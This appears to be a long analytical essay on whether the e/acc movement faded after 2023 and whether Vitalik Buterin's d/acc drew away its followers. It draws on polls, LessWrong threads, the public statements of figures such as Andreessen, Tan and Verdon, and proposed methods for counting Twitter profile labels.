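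The author also found it hard to say what e/acc believed. Its supporters in the film said that AI could cure diseases and that technology has generally been good, but nearly everyone in AI safety agrees, so these claims can't be what the two sides disagree about. Elsewhere, e/accs seemed to believe either that AI will be so powerful that it should replace us or that it will be so slow and unimpressive that it is safe. Commenters asked for examples of the second view, so it may be less common than the post suggests.

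According to the post, e/acc became famous because other people needed it. Opponents found it upsetting and thought about it constantly. Journalists wanted an opposing side to AI safety, and e/acc was colourful and specific. Trolls took it up because it made a good villain. The author suspected that the real opposition gets less attention and looks more like an OpenAI employee who has heard of AI risk, finds the subject annoying, and has never thought about it.

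Press coverage in 2026 gives some support to the view that the offshoots made little difference. In September, Brühl's *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen*, in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, presented the debate about AI's dangers as a contest between effective altruism and accelerationism. A month later, *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității. Când progresul devine dogmă*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, ranked e/acc among the most influential ideologies of the age. Both articles appeared months after people on LessWrong had declared the movement dead. Verdon seems comfortable with the movement's role in this debate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Movie Review* reports that Verdon called *The AI Doc* good and fairly balanced.

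While effective accelerationism was gaining its first famous supporters, effective altruists argued about whether to respond to it at all. Some thought its arguments were too poor and its members too powerless to bother with. Others feared that if they stayed silent, the movement could persuade people who might have listened to a rebuttal.

Judging by the few numbers available, e/acc had more of an audience than a membership. Santiago Cortés reported that Verdon's Beff Jezos account had about 67,000 followers in December 2023, but following an account takes no commitment, and the followers presumably included many of e/acc's opponents. Rohan Pandey's e/acc gathering drew only dozens of people. But an audience can still matter. One commenter described e/acc as an "on ramp" to supporting fast AI development, and argued that such ramps need not be consistent with one another as long as they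 lead to the same place. If so, Verdon's following could have been small and still helped Andreessen's politics.

The thread contains one of the few concrete reports of what happened to e/acc offline. A commenter who called it "a brief meme, which died" said that large e/acc meet-ups in London had ceased to exist, though smaller ones continued under different names, which the commenter did not give. Entrepreneur First, the company behind def/acc, has its roots in London, so some of the renamed meet-ups may have belonged to an offshoot. If they did, the report would be evidence for d/acc's influence, but as it stands it could support either side.

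Another commenter said e/acc collapsed because its members had nothing to do. Apart from posting on Twitter, they lived like anybody else in tech, whereas a lasting movement gives its members important work that sets them apart. D/acc did offer such work. If the commenter is right, d/acc had a better chance of surviving than e/acc, but that doesn't show that d/acc drew members from e/acc.

Many people who replied distinguished the label from the view. Several argued that an accelerationist is someone who thinks the chance of AI catastrophe is very low and therefore wants the benefits soon. One commenter thought e/acc contained a handful of transhumanists with outsized influence on Twitter and a far larger group who expected better medicine, economic growth and a stronger military. They put Tan, Andreessen, Vice President JD Vance and probably most of Silicon Valley in the larger group. A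 commenter inspired by Beff Jezos said they knew quite a lot of e/acc people on X who did not always use the name. On this account, people could stop using the label without changing their views, and rival labels would have had little effect on what they believed.

One reply in the thread comes close to the position Buterin hoped to create. Its writer described themselves as "pro-AI", not e/acc, and was committed to never banning technology. They thought alignment research was very important, as long as the industry could carry on, and were "more or less okay" with mandatory safety practices, though they would prefer voluntary arrangements such as insurance. They used to be sure that existing AI was too weak to be dangerous, but had become uncertain because the systems seemed pretty powerful. They didn't credit d/acc with any of this, and seem to have changed their mind by watching what AI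 could do. Others may have changed their minds the same way, including some who once had e/acc on their profiles.

D/acc hardly comes up. The clearest mention concerns radical leftists who want AI to develop quickly so that today's powerful people have less time to seize control of it. A commenter said that people with this fear of corporate power were closer to Buterin than to e/acc because they wanted public control over AI, which the commenter had never seen an e/acc supporter ask for. The commenter saw d/acc as a position for a different group of people rather than a milder form of e/acc.

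LessWrong is a poor place to estimate the number of accelerationists. Much of the AI safety camp gathers there, and its members have reason to welcome the idea that their noisiest opponents never existed. The post is one person's hunch, and the replies come from whoever chose to answer. E/acc's large online audiences and famous recruits also count against the view that it was nearly all reputation. That view is probably right that e/acc had few committed believers, but wrong if it means that nobody important was paying attention.

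If e/acc was mainly a fashion, it should have faded within a year or so of the excitement of late 2023, whatever Buterin wrote. Boredom would explain a decline in 2024 as well as d/acc would. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether former supporters took up the d/acc label, because bored ones would mostly have stopped using labels altogether.

### A public that wanted AI slowed

Ordinary Americans had little to do with these arguments, and by 2026 most of them thought AI was developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans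 Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) dates the interviews to late September and reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". So most Republicans disagreed about speed with e/acc's richest backers, who were funding their party.

A public turn against AI is a weak explanation for e/acc's decline, because the public was never on e/acc's side. In July 2023 YouGov interviewed 1,001 Americans for a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. So in e/acc's best year, Americans who wanted AI slowed outnumbered those who wanted it faster by nine to one. The later poll's figure of 64% does not mean that worry declined, because the two polls asked different questions.

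Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the 2023 result as showing a gap between elite and popular opinion. E/acc drew its supporters from the elite side. Its followers also liked to think of themselves as rebels, so majority disapproval might even have encouraged them. Public opinion could have hurt e/acc only once that opinion became strong enough to affect people in the industry.

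Opinion did not turn until 2026, although worry about AI was already rising. In the Fox News survey of December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier, and the rise among voters under 30 was 13 points. Then data centres became a local political issue. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites three separate trackers in which opinion moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026.

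Fear of an AI catastrophe returned to national politics that autumn. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. His post passed 100 million views within days. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

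Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument had much to do with the reaction. Jan Leike had posted something very similar when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and it drew 6.1 million views. The audience had changed since then, and now had electricity bills and local data centres to be angry about. This casts some doubt on the theory that d/acc worked because Buterin found a more attractive way to argue for caution, since a blunt warning from the AI safety camp spread further in 2026 than earlier ones had, with almost the same argument.

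The November midterm elections showed how much this affected accelerationist politics. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future could claim wins for 41 of its 48 candidates, but many were in safe seats, and most of those in competitive races lost. HR NEWS, citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two big AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested races in the general election. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

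All this came too late to explain how e/acc faded. Before Coxon resigned, *What is up with e/acc* had already questioned whether the movement existed, and the London meet-ups had ended. Even the turn against data centres came about a year and a half after the supposed peak. Public anger is a much better explanation for anything accelerationists conceded in the second half of 2026, when senators and voters gave them reasons to sound careful that had nothing to do with Buterin. A concession from early 2024 would be stronger evidence that d/acc had an effect, because public pressure was weaker then and Buterin's essay was recent.

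The anger does not seem to have changed what e/acc's richest backers wanted. After the election, Leading the Future said it would keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

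## Who dropped the e/acc label and who joined the offshoots

Marc Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc supporters with the clearest public record since 2023, have not moved to defensive accelerationism (d/acc). There is less evidence about other famous supporters, and nobody seems to have counted the ordinary ones. More is known about the people who built the offshoots. They seem to have come mainly from Ethereum and from circles that already took AI's dangers seriously, so d/acc probably grew mostly by recruiting people who had never been part of e/acc.

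### The famous adopters

Andreessen's attachment to the e/acc label was loose from the start. In an early-2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, he called himself "an un-ironic accelerationist", explaining that most accelerationists, on the left or the right, want to speed things up in order to break them, whereas he wanted more growth. He thought fifty years of stagnation had turned politics into a zero-sum fight. That argument doesn't depend on thermodynamics, or even on AI, but he had added the e/acc tag by that September.

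The latest dated account of Andreessen's views is from June 2026, when he and Girishankar discussed AI and industrial policy for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). ("P(doom)" is slang for the estimated probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) According to his firm's summary, Andreessen argued that AI's largest effects are still to come and that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and a lack of infrastructure. This doesn't settle which label he would use today, but he seems to have kept the belief even if he has dropped the label. Someone who had come round to Buterin's view would probably see some of the danger in AI itself, and Andreessen was still blaming the rules around it.

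Garry Tan was the next most prominent adopter. Forbes reported that he called Beff Jezos "brother" (Baker-White, 2023), and Mother Jones reported that he and Martin Shkreli had both put "e/acc" in their display names. Tan's reasons for adopting the label may not have been mainly about AI. The New Atlantis described him as one of several technologists who had responded to the public backlash against their industry by trying to fix something concrete, in his case San Francisco. He organised recall campaigns against local officials and supported GrowSF, a political group that works on homelessness and public safety. Someone who used "e/acc" to mean that things should get built could agree with nearly all of Buterin's essay and see no reason to change labels.

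By 2026 Tan was writing software for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. AI Engineer's *Garry Tan*, a conference biography, introduces him as the head of Y Combinator and the developer of open-source tools that give these agents a lasting memory of how an organisation works. That project could fit either label, because Buterin favours open-source AI and e/acc favours more AI of every kind. The biography's introduction does not mention his politics, but conference biographies rarely do, so the missing e/acc tag is no sign that he changed his mind. If he has stopped using the tag, he doesn't seem to have explained why.

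Even less is clear about the rest. It is uncertain whether Shkreli still uses the tag. Chris Prucha, Ciaran Lee and Jim O'Neill may never have added it, so they can't be counted as having dropped it. O'Neill became deputy secretary of health in the Trump administration in 2025, which gives him good reason to keep such labels off his profile whatever he believes about AI.

Baker-White wrote that Andreessen, Tan and "several dozen other Silicon Valley luminaries" had begun aligning with the movement. This is probably the closest anyone has come to counting its prominent supporters, though "aligning" could mean anything from adding the tag to praising a meme. If several of them had publicly switched to d/acc, Buterin's admirers would have had good reason to mention it. In the July 2024 interview, Wiblin cited Andreessen's repost as an example of the essay's appeal to people who were sceptical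 about AI risk. A convert would have been a much better example, but he didn't mention one. This is weak evidence that there were none, since he may not have known of any, but eight months after the essay he was in a good position to know.

### What happened to the founders

The newsletter that introduced e/acc in May 2022 had four pseudonymous authors, and at least one of them had drifted away by the time of the early-2023 Space. When "Zesty", presumably the newsletter's @zestular, came up there, someone said he was "lost to the wind", and Bayeslord said he was taking a break from Twitter. D/acc can't have been a reason he left, because Buterin didn't propose it until about eight months later.

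Online movements often lose members, including founders. Showing that d/acc drew people away from e/acc would require evidence that people left faster after November 2023 than before, or that those who left later went to d/acc in particular.

Bayeslord would have been the founder most likely to convert, because Buterin shared the fear of total surveillance that had brought Bayeslord to e/acc. "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," Bayeslord said in the same Space. But when he appeared with Verdon on Upstream's podcast eleven days after the essay, he still spoke for e/acc. He also objected partly to the people on the other side. The New Atlantis quotes him as wanting "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose", and Buterin had thanked some of the people Bayeslord called apocalyptoids for their comments on his draft.

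It's unclear what Bayeslord calls himself now. Verdon spoke for e/acc in the March 2026 debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, but each side had only one speaker, so Bayeslord's absence doesn't show that he had left e/acc.

Less famous supporters reportedly went quiet or moved on to other arguments. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, the 2026 essay that dates e/acc's peak to summer 2024, says those who remained had stopped praising a future technology and were trying to persuade each other that their own ways of using AI were morally or technically superior.

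### People who were cautious all along

A careless count could overstate the number of converts to d/acc, because many technologists already held something like Buterin's view in 2023. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, is the clearest case. He was enthusiastic about technology in general, but in September 2023, before Buterin published, he wrote on Twitter that AI development should slow down a lot. On a scale where a pause was 0 and the current speed was 10, he wanted a 1 or a 2. Two months later OpenAI's board made him interim chief executive for the few days between Altman's firing and return, and accelerationists treated him as a decel. In 2025 he co-founded Softmax, an alignment company. Someone who looked only at his later career might mistake him for a tech optimist whom d/acc had made more cautious.

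Grimes was also friendly with the accelerationists without sharing their view of AI. In a Twitter Space in March 2023 she told e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out", that staff at non-profits were panicking and lobbying for regulation as a result, and that powerful people were watching. Elon Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training that same month, and by December, Baker-White reported, he was praising Beff Jezos's memes with fire emojis. So a person could worry about AI and enjoy e/acc at the same time, well before anyone had a name for the combination.

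Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay describes how technologists regrouped after the backlash that followed the 2016 election. One of the groups was progress studies, which grew out of a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Its followers study what makes living standards rise, and many want to remove obstacles to housing, clean energy and scientific research. They were pro-technology before e/acc existed and did not need its label, so a reader of progress studies who took up d/acc in 2024 would have added to its support without leaving e/acc.

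### Entrepreneur First's programme

The person who did most to turn Buterin's idea into companies also came from the cautious side. Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which brings talented people together and helps them start companies. In 2023 he was also the British prime minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Clifford (2024) announced in *Introducing def/acc at EF* on 20 May that he would personally run a small group of founders in London that September. He called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world, and thought it was the best way to speed up technology "while taking risk seriously".

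Entrepreneur First gave founders a stipend to cover twelve weeks of living expenses while they looked for co-founders and tried out ideas. In exchange, it got an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. It then worked with the founders for another twelve weeks, in London or San Francisco, to prepare them to raise money from other investors.

80,000 Hours described these terms at the start of its interview with Buterin. Entrepreneur First had extended the deadline for people inspired by the interview and gave them a separate web address to apply through. The programme was therefore recruiting from an audience close to effective altruism, e/acc's original target. Some e/acc supporters presumably listened too, especially since the guest was Buterin, but someone hoping mainly to win over e/acc's followers would not have started there.

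An e/acc founder who applied to Entrepreneur First would not have had to give up much. Microsoft offered Entrepreneur First's start-ups credits for its cloud service, including clusters of the specialised chips used to train AI, and described one group of founders as themed around "defensive acceleration". The founders could train their own models at scale or build on existing ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. They could work as fast as any other AI start-up, with the same tools, and differed only in what they built.

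Applying to the programme is much better evidence of commitment than adding a tag, because it takes months of work and possibly means giving up a job. It is weaker evidence of a change of belief, because the stipend and possible investment gave founders a reason to describe an existing idea as defensive. Someone already planning a computer-security company could have done that without changing the plan. Clifford also called the group small, so the programme would have moved very few people even if every member had been a former e/acc supporter, and nothing about how it recruited suggests that most were.

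The start-ups could still have influenced e/acc indirectly by making defensive companies look profitable and exciting. Buterin hoped for something like this when he told developers they could make money from d/acc. Any such influence would take years to appear, since a company founded in late 2024 would still be young at the end of 2026.

### Ethereum's d/acc days

Ethereum's conferences became the home of Buterin's own version of the label, d/acc. Devcon, the main gathering of Ethereum developers, held a d/acc day in Bangkok in November 2024, and Devconnect held another in Buenos Aires in November 2025. The Ethereum Foundation runs both conferences, and most attendees came because they work on Ethereum. High attendance would show that Ethereum developers liked an idea from their most famous colleague, but it would be little evidence about e/acc unless somebody had asked attendees what they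 called themselves in 2023.

Some people in the audience may well have been former e/acc supporters, because the crypto and e/acc communities overlapped. Both distrust regulators and like to build things without asking permission. But the overlap also makes it harder to identify people who switched, since an Ethereum developer who liked e/acc in 2023 and attended a d/acc day in 2024 may never have seen a conflict between the two.

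Much of the biosecurity work that Buterin includes in d/acc also came before the label. He set up Balvi, a fund for research on Covid and future pandemics, before he wrote his essay. Scientists who develop better air filters or vaccines could easily join d/acc without changing their views, since Buterin had built part of the idea around work like theirs. Few of them are likely to have been accelerationists.

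The podcast In The Clouds gives some idea of the people who took up d/acc without working on Ethereum or running a start-up. Its hosts, Hunter and Sam, call it the first d/acc podcast and devoted an episode to the essay Buterin published a year after his first. They promise to cover superintelligence, privacy, cryptography, brain–computer interfaces, decentralised systems and "cybernetics and human augmentation", but do not list vaccines or clean air. Their topics are the parts of d/acc closest to crypto and transhumanism, and several would have been familiar to Verdon's followers. If many people moved from e/acc to d/acc, some probably listened to programmes like this. However, the hosts do not describe themselves as former accelerationists in their introduction, and they talk about preserving "human agency", which was never an e/acc slogan.

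The offshoots' organisers came from Ethereum, company building and government work on AI safety, and they addressed audiences in crypto and effective altruism. They do not seem to have openly appealed to e/acc's own followers. Buterin's "subspecies" line comes closest.

### What the tag said about belief

Someone who replaced "e/acc" with "d/acc" in their profile in early 2024 would not necessarily have changed their mind about AI, because views on AI were only one of several reasons people chose these labels. Santiago Cortés quotes Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, comparing the tags to the names of colleges in social media profiles. People want to show that they belong to something larger that reflects well on them. The e/acc tag also gave them a common enemy. A person could lose interest in that enemy, or find a group that reflected better on them, without changing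 their opinion of the technology.

Sub-labels were also common inside e/acc before Buterin's essay. In September 2023 a Twitter user joked that anyone who claimed to be Beff Jezos should have to "name 10 e/acc forks". Adding a variant of the tag was therefore normal for an e/acc supporter, and may have looked more like a joke or a refinement than a departure. Santiago Cortés thought that as the labels multiplied, people brought in new terms "without much change to the core ideas". Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI magazine The Gradient, told her that people can have opinions without turning them into a label.

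E/acc's supporters also disagreed on subjects much larger than the name. The New Atlantis reported an informal Twitter poll in which effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. One start-up founder in a late-2023 article about the movement was a recent convert to Eastern Orthodox Christianity who felt that God drove him to build and hoped one day to commission a cathedral. He seems unlikely to have shared Verdon's hope that consciousness will leave biology behind. Asparouhova noted that many of the technologists who liked e/acc did not work on AI and were reacting against a general gloom about their industry. Buterin's main disagreement with e/acc was about AI, so there was little for him to change in the views of supporters who had never thought much about it.

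People who used the e/acc label seem to have held different views. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI and strongly opposes e/acc, wrote in December 2023 that according to surveys, "perhaps roughly 15%" of people willing to put the label in their Twitter profiles endorsed Verdon's position on human extinction. As Mowshowitz understood it, Verdon favoured actions that would probably kill all humans, and was at peace with that.

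The figure is hard to trace further back. Mowshowitz wrote "surveys" in the plural, but did not say in his text who ran them, how many people answered or what they were asked. The most likely source is one or more Twitter polls, like the one about left and right. Anyone can vote in such a poll, including critics who enjoy making e/acc look bad. If 100 people answered and 15 chose the most extreme option, but 10 of those 15 were hostile or joking, then only 5 of the remaining 90, or about 6%, believed it. Even if everyone answered honestly, a sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

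The wording matters just as much, because "human extinction" can mean different things. Some of Verdon's defenders told Mowshowitz he had misunderstood the position. They said Verdon expected machines to be conscious, and expected markets to keep AI from killing people, since a massacre would destroy value. On that reading, Verdon would accept a future without biological humans but was not recommending that anyone be killed. In another online discussion, someone defending e/acc called human extinction an acceptable risk that the world was already running. It isn't obvious which option he would have chosen, because he thought it was clearly fine for only posthumans to be left, "for some values of posthuman", but then said that taking the subject too seriously felt silly.

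The 15% figure still deserves some weight, because Mowshowitz would have had a stronger case against e/acc if most of its supporters had shared Verdon's view. He made a point of saying that they didn't, and added that most of them had probably not thought such scenarios through.

If he was even roughly right, a large majority of e/acc's supporters wanted humans to survive before they had ever heard of d/acc. Those who said so in 2024 or 2025 may have sounded more moderate to people who knew the movement through Verdon, but they had probably held that view all along. This may also explain why d/acc could win friendly readers among them without winning converts, since Buterin was defending something they had never meant to give up.

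### The missing count

No one seems to have published monthly counts of profiles with e/acc or d/acc in them. This could be done, at least partly, since researchers have already counted other words this way. Jones (2021), in *A dataset for the study of identity at scale*, measured how common particular words were in American Twitter users' bios each year from 2015 to 2020. *LGBTQ Visibility Measured Consistently and Persistently in US Twitter Bios* (2024) did this daily for 2012 to 2023, a period that includes e/acc's first year and a half.

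The method works because Twitter used to send researchers a copy of the author's profile with every tweet, so anyone who saved a random sample of tweets also saved a dated sample of profiles. To get a yearly figure, a researcher divides the number of users whose bio contains the word by the total number of users in the sample. The bios are useful evidence because Twitter doesn't suggest any wording, so people choose their own.

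A count of e/acc would need a few changes:

- It would have to include display names as well as bios, because that is where Tan and Shkreli put the tag. A search of bios alone could miss some of the movement's best-known supporters.
- The slash could cause trouble. Software that splits text at punctuation would turn "e/acc" into "e" and "acc", and the label would vanish from the results.
- It would have to follow the same accounts over time. A total for each label can't show whether d/acc's users used to be e/acc or came from somewhere else.

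Following individual accounts is harder than counting them. If the archive holds a random 1% of all tweets, someone who tweets 100 times a year has about a 63% chance of appearing in it at least once that year. Detecting a switch requires seeing them both before and after, which has only about a 40% chance. For someone who tweets 20 times a year, that chance falls to about 3%. E/acc's most vocal supporters posted constantly and would nearly all appear, so the results would describe them much better than the quiet majority.

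A rise in visible profiles also may not mean that more people have adopted a label. The 2024 study counted active accounts and found that those with LGBTQ terms in their bios were especially visible on days with political or violent events, perhaps at least partly because the same people post more on such days. A similar count of e/acc profiles would probably show a jump on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, even if nobody new had added the tag.

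Once those problems are handled, a table could show how many of the people with e/acc in their profiles in November 2023 had only e/acc, both e/acc and d/acc, only d/acc, or neither a year later. If d/acc drew people away, a noticeable share should have only d/acc, and people should have dropped e/acc faster after the essay than before it. If people left out of boredom, nearly all of those who dropped e/acc should have neither label.

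The same switchers could be a large share of d/acc but a small share of e/acc. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 people used the e/acc label, 200 used d/acc, and 50 had moved from e/acc to d/acc. Those 50 would be a quarter of d/acc's supporters, and a speaker at a d/acc day could truthfully say that the movement was full of former accelerationists. E/acc would have lost only 1% of its supporters. The claim that d/acc drained e/acc depends on the share e/acc lost, while anecdotes about converts mostly reflect their share of d/acc.

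The average Twitter bio changes about once a year, so someone Buterin persuaded in December 2023 might not have removed the e/acc tag until late 2024. By then def/acc had started, Trump had won the election, and the excitement of the previous year had passed. Even with a complete count of removals, it would be hard to separate d/acc's effect from the effects of these other changes.

Archived data becomes scarce just when it would be most useful. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, the year Buterin published his essay, and the 2024 study stops at the end of that year. For the months after November 2023, the best substitute is the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Its copies of Twitter profiles are patchy, especially after Twitter began to limit what visitors could see without logging in. But it copies famous accounts more often, so it should be possible to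 check Andreessen, Tan, Shkreli, Prucha, Lee and O'Neill individually. This might narrow the date when each of them added or removed the tag to within a few weeks or months, and their posts from around that time might show why.

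## How e/acc leaders' arguments and tone changed, 2022–2026

The leaders of e/acc kept talking in public after 2023, so it is easier to check whether they moderated than whether their followers left. Moderation would mean that Verdon, Bayeslord or Andreessen came to admit a serious danger from AI, accepted some limit on its development, stopped treating it as acceptable for machines to replace humans, or spoke of opponents with more respect. Verdon is much ruder in short posts than in long conversations, so comparing a post from 2023 with an interview from 2026 would exaggerate any change in his tone.

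### Enemies and debates in 2023

In 2023 Verdon wrote as if there were only two sides. According to Dodds, he told his followers not to be "on the side of death" and repeatedly called effective altruism a "death cult". When OpenAI's board fired Altman that November, Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo" in a war, and Verdon announced that "No one will trust doomers ever again". Someone familiar with the board's thinking later told Dodds that fear of extinction had played little part and that the board mainly worried about Altman escaping its supervision. If that source is right, Verdon had blamed the AI safety camp for something it mostly hadn't done. Andreessen's manifesto was at least as harsh, listing enemies and claiming that blocking AI amounts to killing.

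Verdon was also reluctant to face some of his critics. By December 2023 he had backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Then the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, on whose show Verdon had earlier been keen to appear, offered to debate him. Verdon refused and accused Patel of crypto grift. In case Verdon was worried about fairness, Patel offered to drop the moderator and stream the debate live, but Verdon refused again. He did agree to debate Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and a prediction market gave that debate an 83% chance of happening. These details come from a blogger who strongly opposed Verdon, but the exchanges with Patel were public.

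Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted that he and Verdon had much to debate. In his view, they expected the same outcome from unrestrained AI, but he thought it terrible and Verdon thought it good.

In an interview that the physicist Steve Hsu published on the podcast Manifold in July 2026, Verdon explained his online tone as a tactic. He recalled that Twitter's algorithm had rewarded both furious agreement and furious disagreement, which pushed opinion on any subject to two extremes. He thought the AI labs were all at the cautious extreme, so he decided to take the opposite one through an "instrumental character", Beff Jezos, even if his own opinions lay somewhere between. He said a nuanced tweet took him a long time and found few readers, while he could post a hundred short ones a day.

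The claim that the posts were partly a performance is convenient in hindsight, but some evidence from 2023 supports it. In the long Twitter Space early that year, Verdon granted that more variety brings more potential for harm as well as for good. Bayeslord also said that year that e/acc had nothing against alignment research. If the founders were partly performing, the posts overstate how extreme they were at the start, and a milder tone later would be weak evidence that anybody had changed their mind.

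### Open source and the fear of concentrated power

By the end of 2024, Verdon was talking much more about who would control AI. That December, the libertarian magazine Reason published *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), an interview subtitled "Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?" Verdon wanted a right to own the computing power that runs AI, similar to the right to own guns under the Second Amendment to the US Constitution. Part of the interview dealt with why open-source AI needs no regulation. Reason wrote in its introduction that his company, Extropic, aimed to ensure that artificial general intelligence arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

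He explained his reasoning more fully in the Manifold interview, arguing that a government that banned AI chips for everyone else would hold enormous power and use it to get more. He also wanted free-speech rights to cover "synthetic speech", so that no central body could decide what AI systems may think, and through them what people may think. He said not everyone would need a supercomputer in the basement, but the gap between the strongest party and the rest should be smaller.

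This sounds like Buterin, whose essay came out on 27 November 2023, thirteen months before the Reason interview. But Verdon's side was almost certainly using the same imagery before the essay appeared. Extropic co-sponsored the party that November where Grimes played, and Dodds reported that one of the banners there read "COME AND TAKE IT". Texan rebels put those words on a flag in 1835 when Mexican troops wanted their cannon back, and American gun owners have used them ever since. The founders had already opposed top-down control in their 2022 notes. Verdon emphasized that opposition more between 2023 and 2024, and Buterin's essay is only one of several possible reasons. Who should control AI was also a current political question at the time of the interview, because a new administration was about to take office and California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate AI.

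Verdon fears that some people will have too much control over powerful AI, while the AI safety camp mainly fears that people will lose control of it, so his talk of concentrated power does not concede that camp's main point. The remedies can conflict, because spreading AI more widely makes the first danger less likely and the second more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every company running a very powerful AI has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one company loses control is then 1% with one company and nearly 10% with ten. Buterin worries about both dangers, so he combined decentralization with special caution about superintelligence. Verdon took up only the decentralization, which he already believed in.

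Bayeslord is much harder to compare across the years. He talked with Asparouhova in February 2024, but too little of what he has said since is on record to show a trend. He already approved of alignment research and dreaded surveillance before d/acc, so d/acc can't have caused either view.

### What Verdon accepted by 2026

Verdon's 2026 conversation with Hsu is the best test of whether Verdon had become more moderate, because it was long and relaxed and covered every relevant subject. Hsu recorded it during a conference at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where much of the AI safety camp gathers. Hsu was friendly and agreed with most of what Verdon said, so Verdon had little need to sound more cautious than he was.

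He did admit to a serious danger, and said the greatest was a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest, because the stronger party could predict and dominate the weaker. He imagined each country building a single, extremely powerful AI, and then large wars between them. In his worst case, a world government takes over the leading laboratories, persuades people that they are too irresponsible to have AI, and manufactures their consent to everything else. He said he would rather die than let that happen.

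He was far less worried about the machines. He argued that today's systems have little or no interest in preserving themselves. He said they start up, work from a set of notes, like the man with amnesia in the film *Memento*, and shut down. He allowed that machines might later come to want to survive. But he expected the trouble to come from humans who wanted to unplug them or bomb data centres, since that would give the machines a reason to fight. He called this "hyperstition", meaning that people help to bring about the future they keep thinking about. His advice to a frightened person at a party was to stop thinking about AI doom, because he thought that would make it less likely.

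The idea is somewhat convincing when researchers create a danger in order to study it, as in Verdon's example of a virus escaping from a laboratory. It is much less convincing as a general answer. People who worry that an AI will accidentally pursue the wrong goal are describing a fault that its makers never intended and could overlook just as easily if nobody were worried.

Verdon came close to defensive accelerationism on one point. He accepted that people can use AI to cause chaos, and said the antidote is better AI to harden computer and biological systems. Buterin's list of defensive technologies covers both. But Buterin wants people to favour defence deliberately, even where the market would not, while Verdon wants rivals to have roughly equal AI and trusts them to hold each other in check.

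Verdon said his views on government had changed. He used to be "all about just pure decentralization", but by 2026 he thought some balance was important. He reasoned that only a little information can reach the top of any large system, so only a little control should come back down. His model was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which sets an interest rate and leaves the other decisions to companies. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI", he said, but he thought no proposal at the time had the right scope and that "no regulation is best" until people understood how the technology works.

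This is a concession in principle, since the 2022 notes had treated top-down rules as a drag on adaptation, but he still opposed every rule anyone was proposing. The AI safety camp thinks that not understanding a powerful technology is a reason to restrict it, and he drew the opposite conclusion. He said he had reached his new view "from first principles", and he mentioned neither Buterin nor d/acc in the interview, although he had debated Buterin in person a few months earlier. It is also unlikely that d/acc caused the change, because a movement for decentralization would hardly have persuaded him that a little more central control was needed.

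In reply to Verdon, Hsu suggested that the AI safety camp would accept as much variety as possible, provided the chance of disaster for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because important inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes as disasters. But good and bad extremes often come from different projects. For example, a rule that stops someone from building a deadlier virus does little to hinder cancer research.

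Verdon's explanation of why governments improve more slowly than companies provides a further objection. Badly run companies die and better ones replace them, but he said countries can't be allowed to fail in the same way because it would be devastating for the people who live there. An accident with a very powerful AI could harm at least as many people as the collapse of a country, so by his own reasoning trial and error is a poor way to learn about such AI.

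He had not changed his mind about machines succeeding humans. He repeated the founding notes' comparison with geocentrism, telling Hsu that criticising e/acc for not putting humans first was like "yelling at Galileo". He thought people could stay as they are and gradually die out, change their own genes quickly, or merge with machines, and that there would also be machines with no tie to humans. "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening," he said. He also wanted to discuss how to align human culture with the survival of machines, as well as the reverse.

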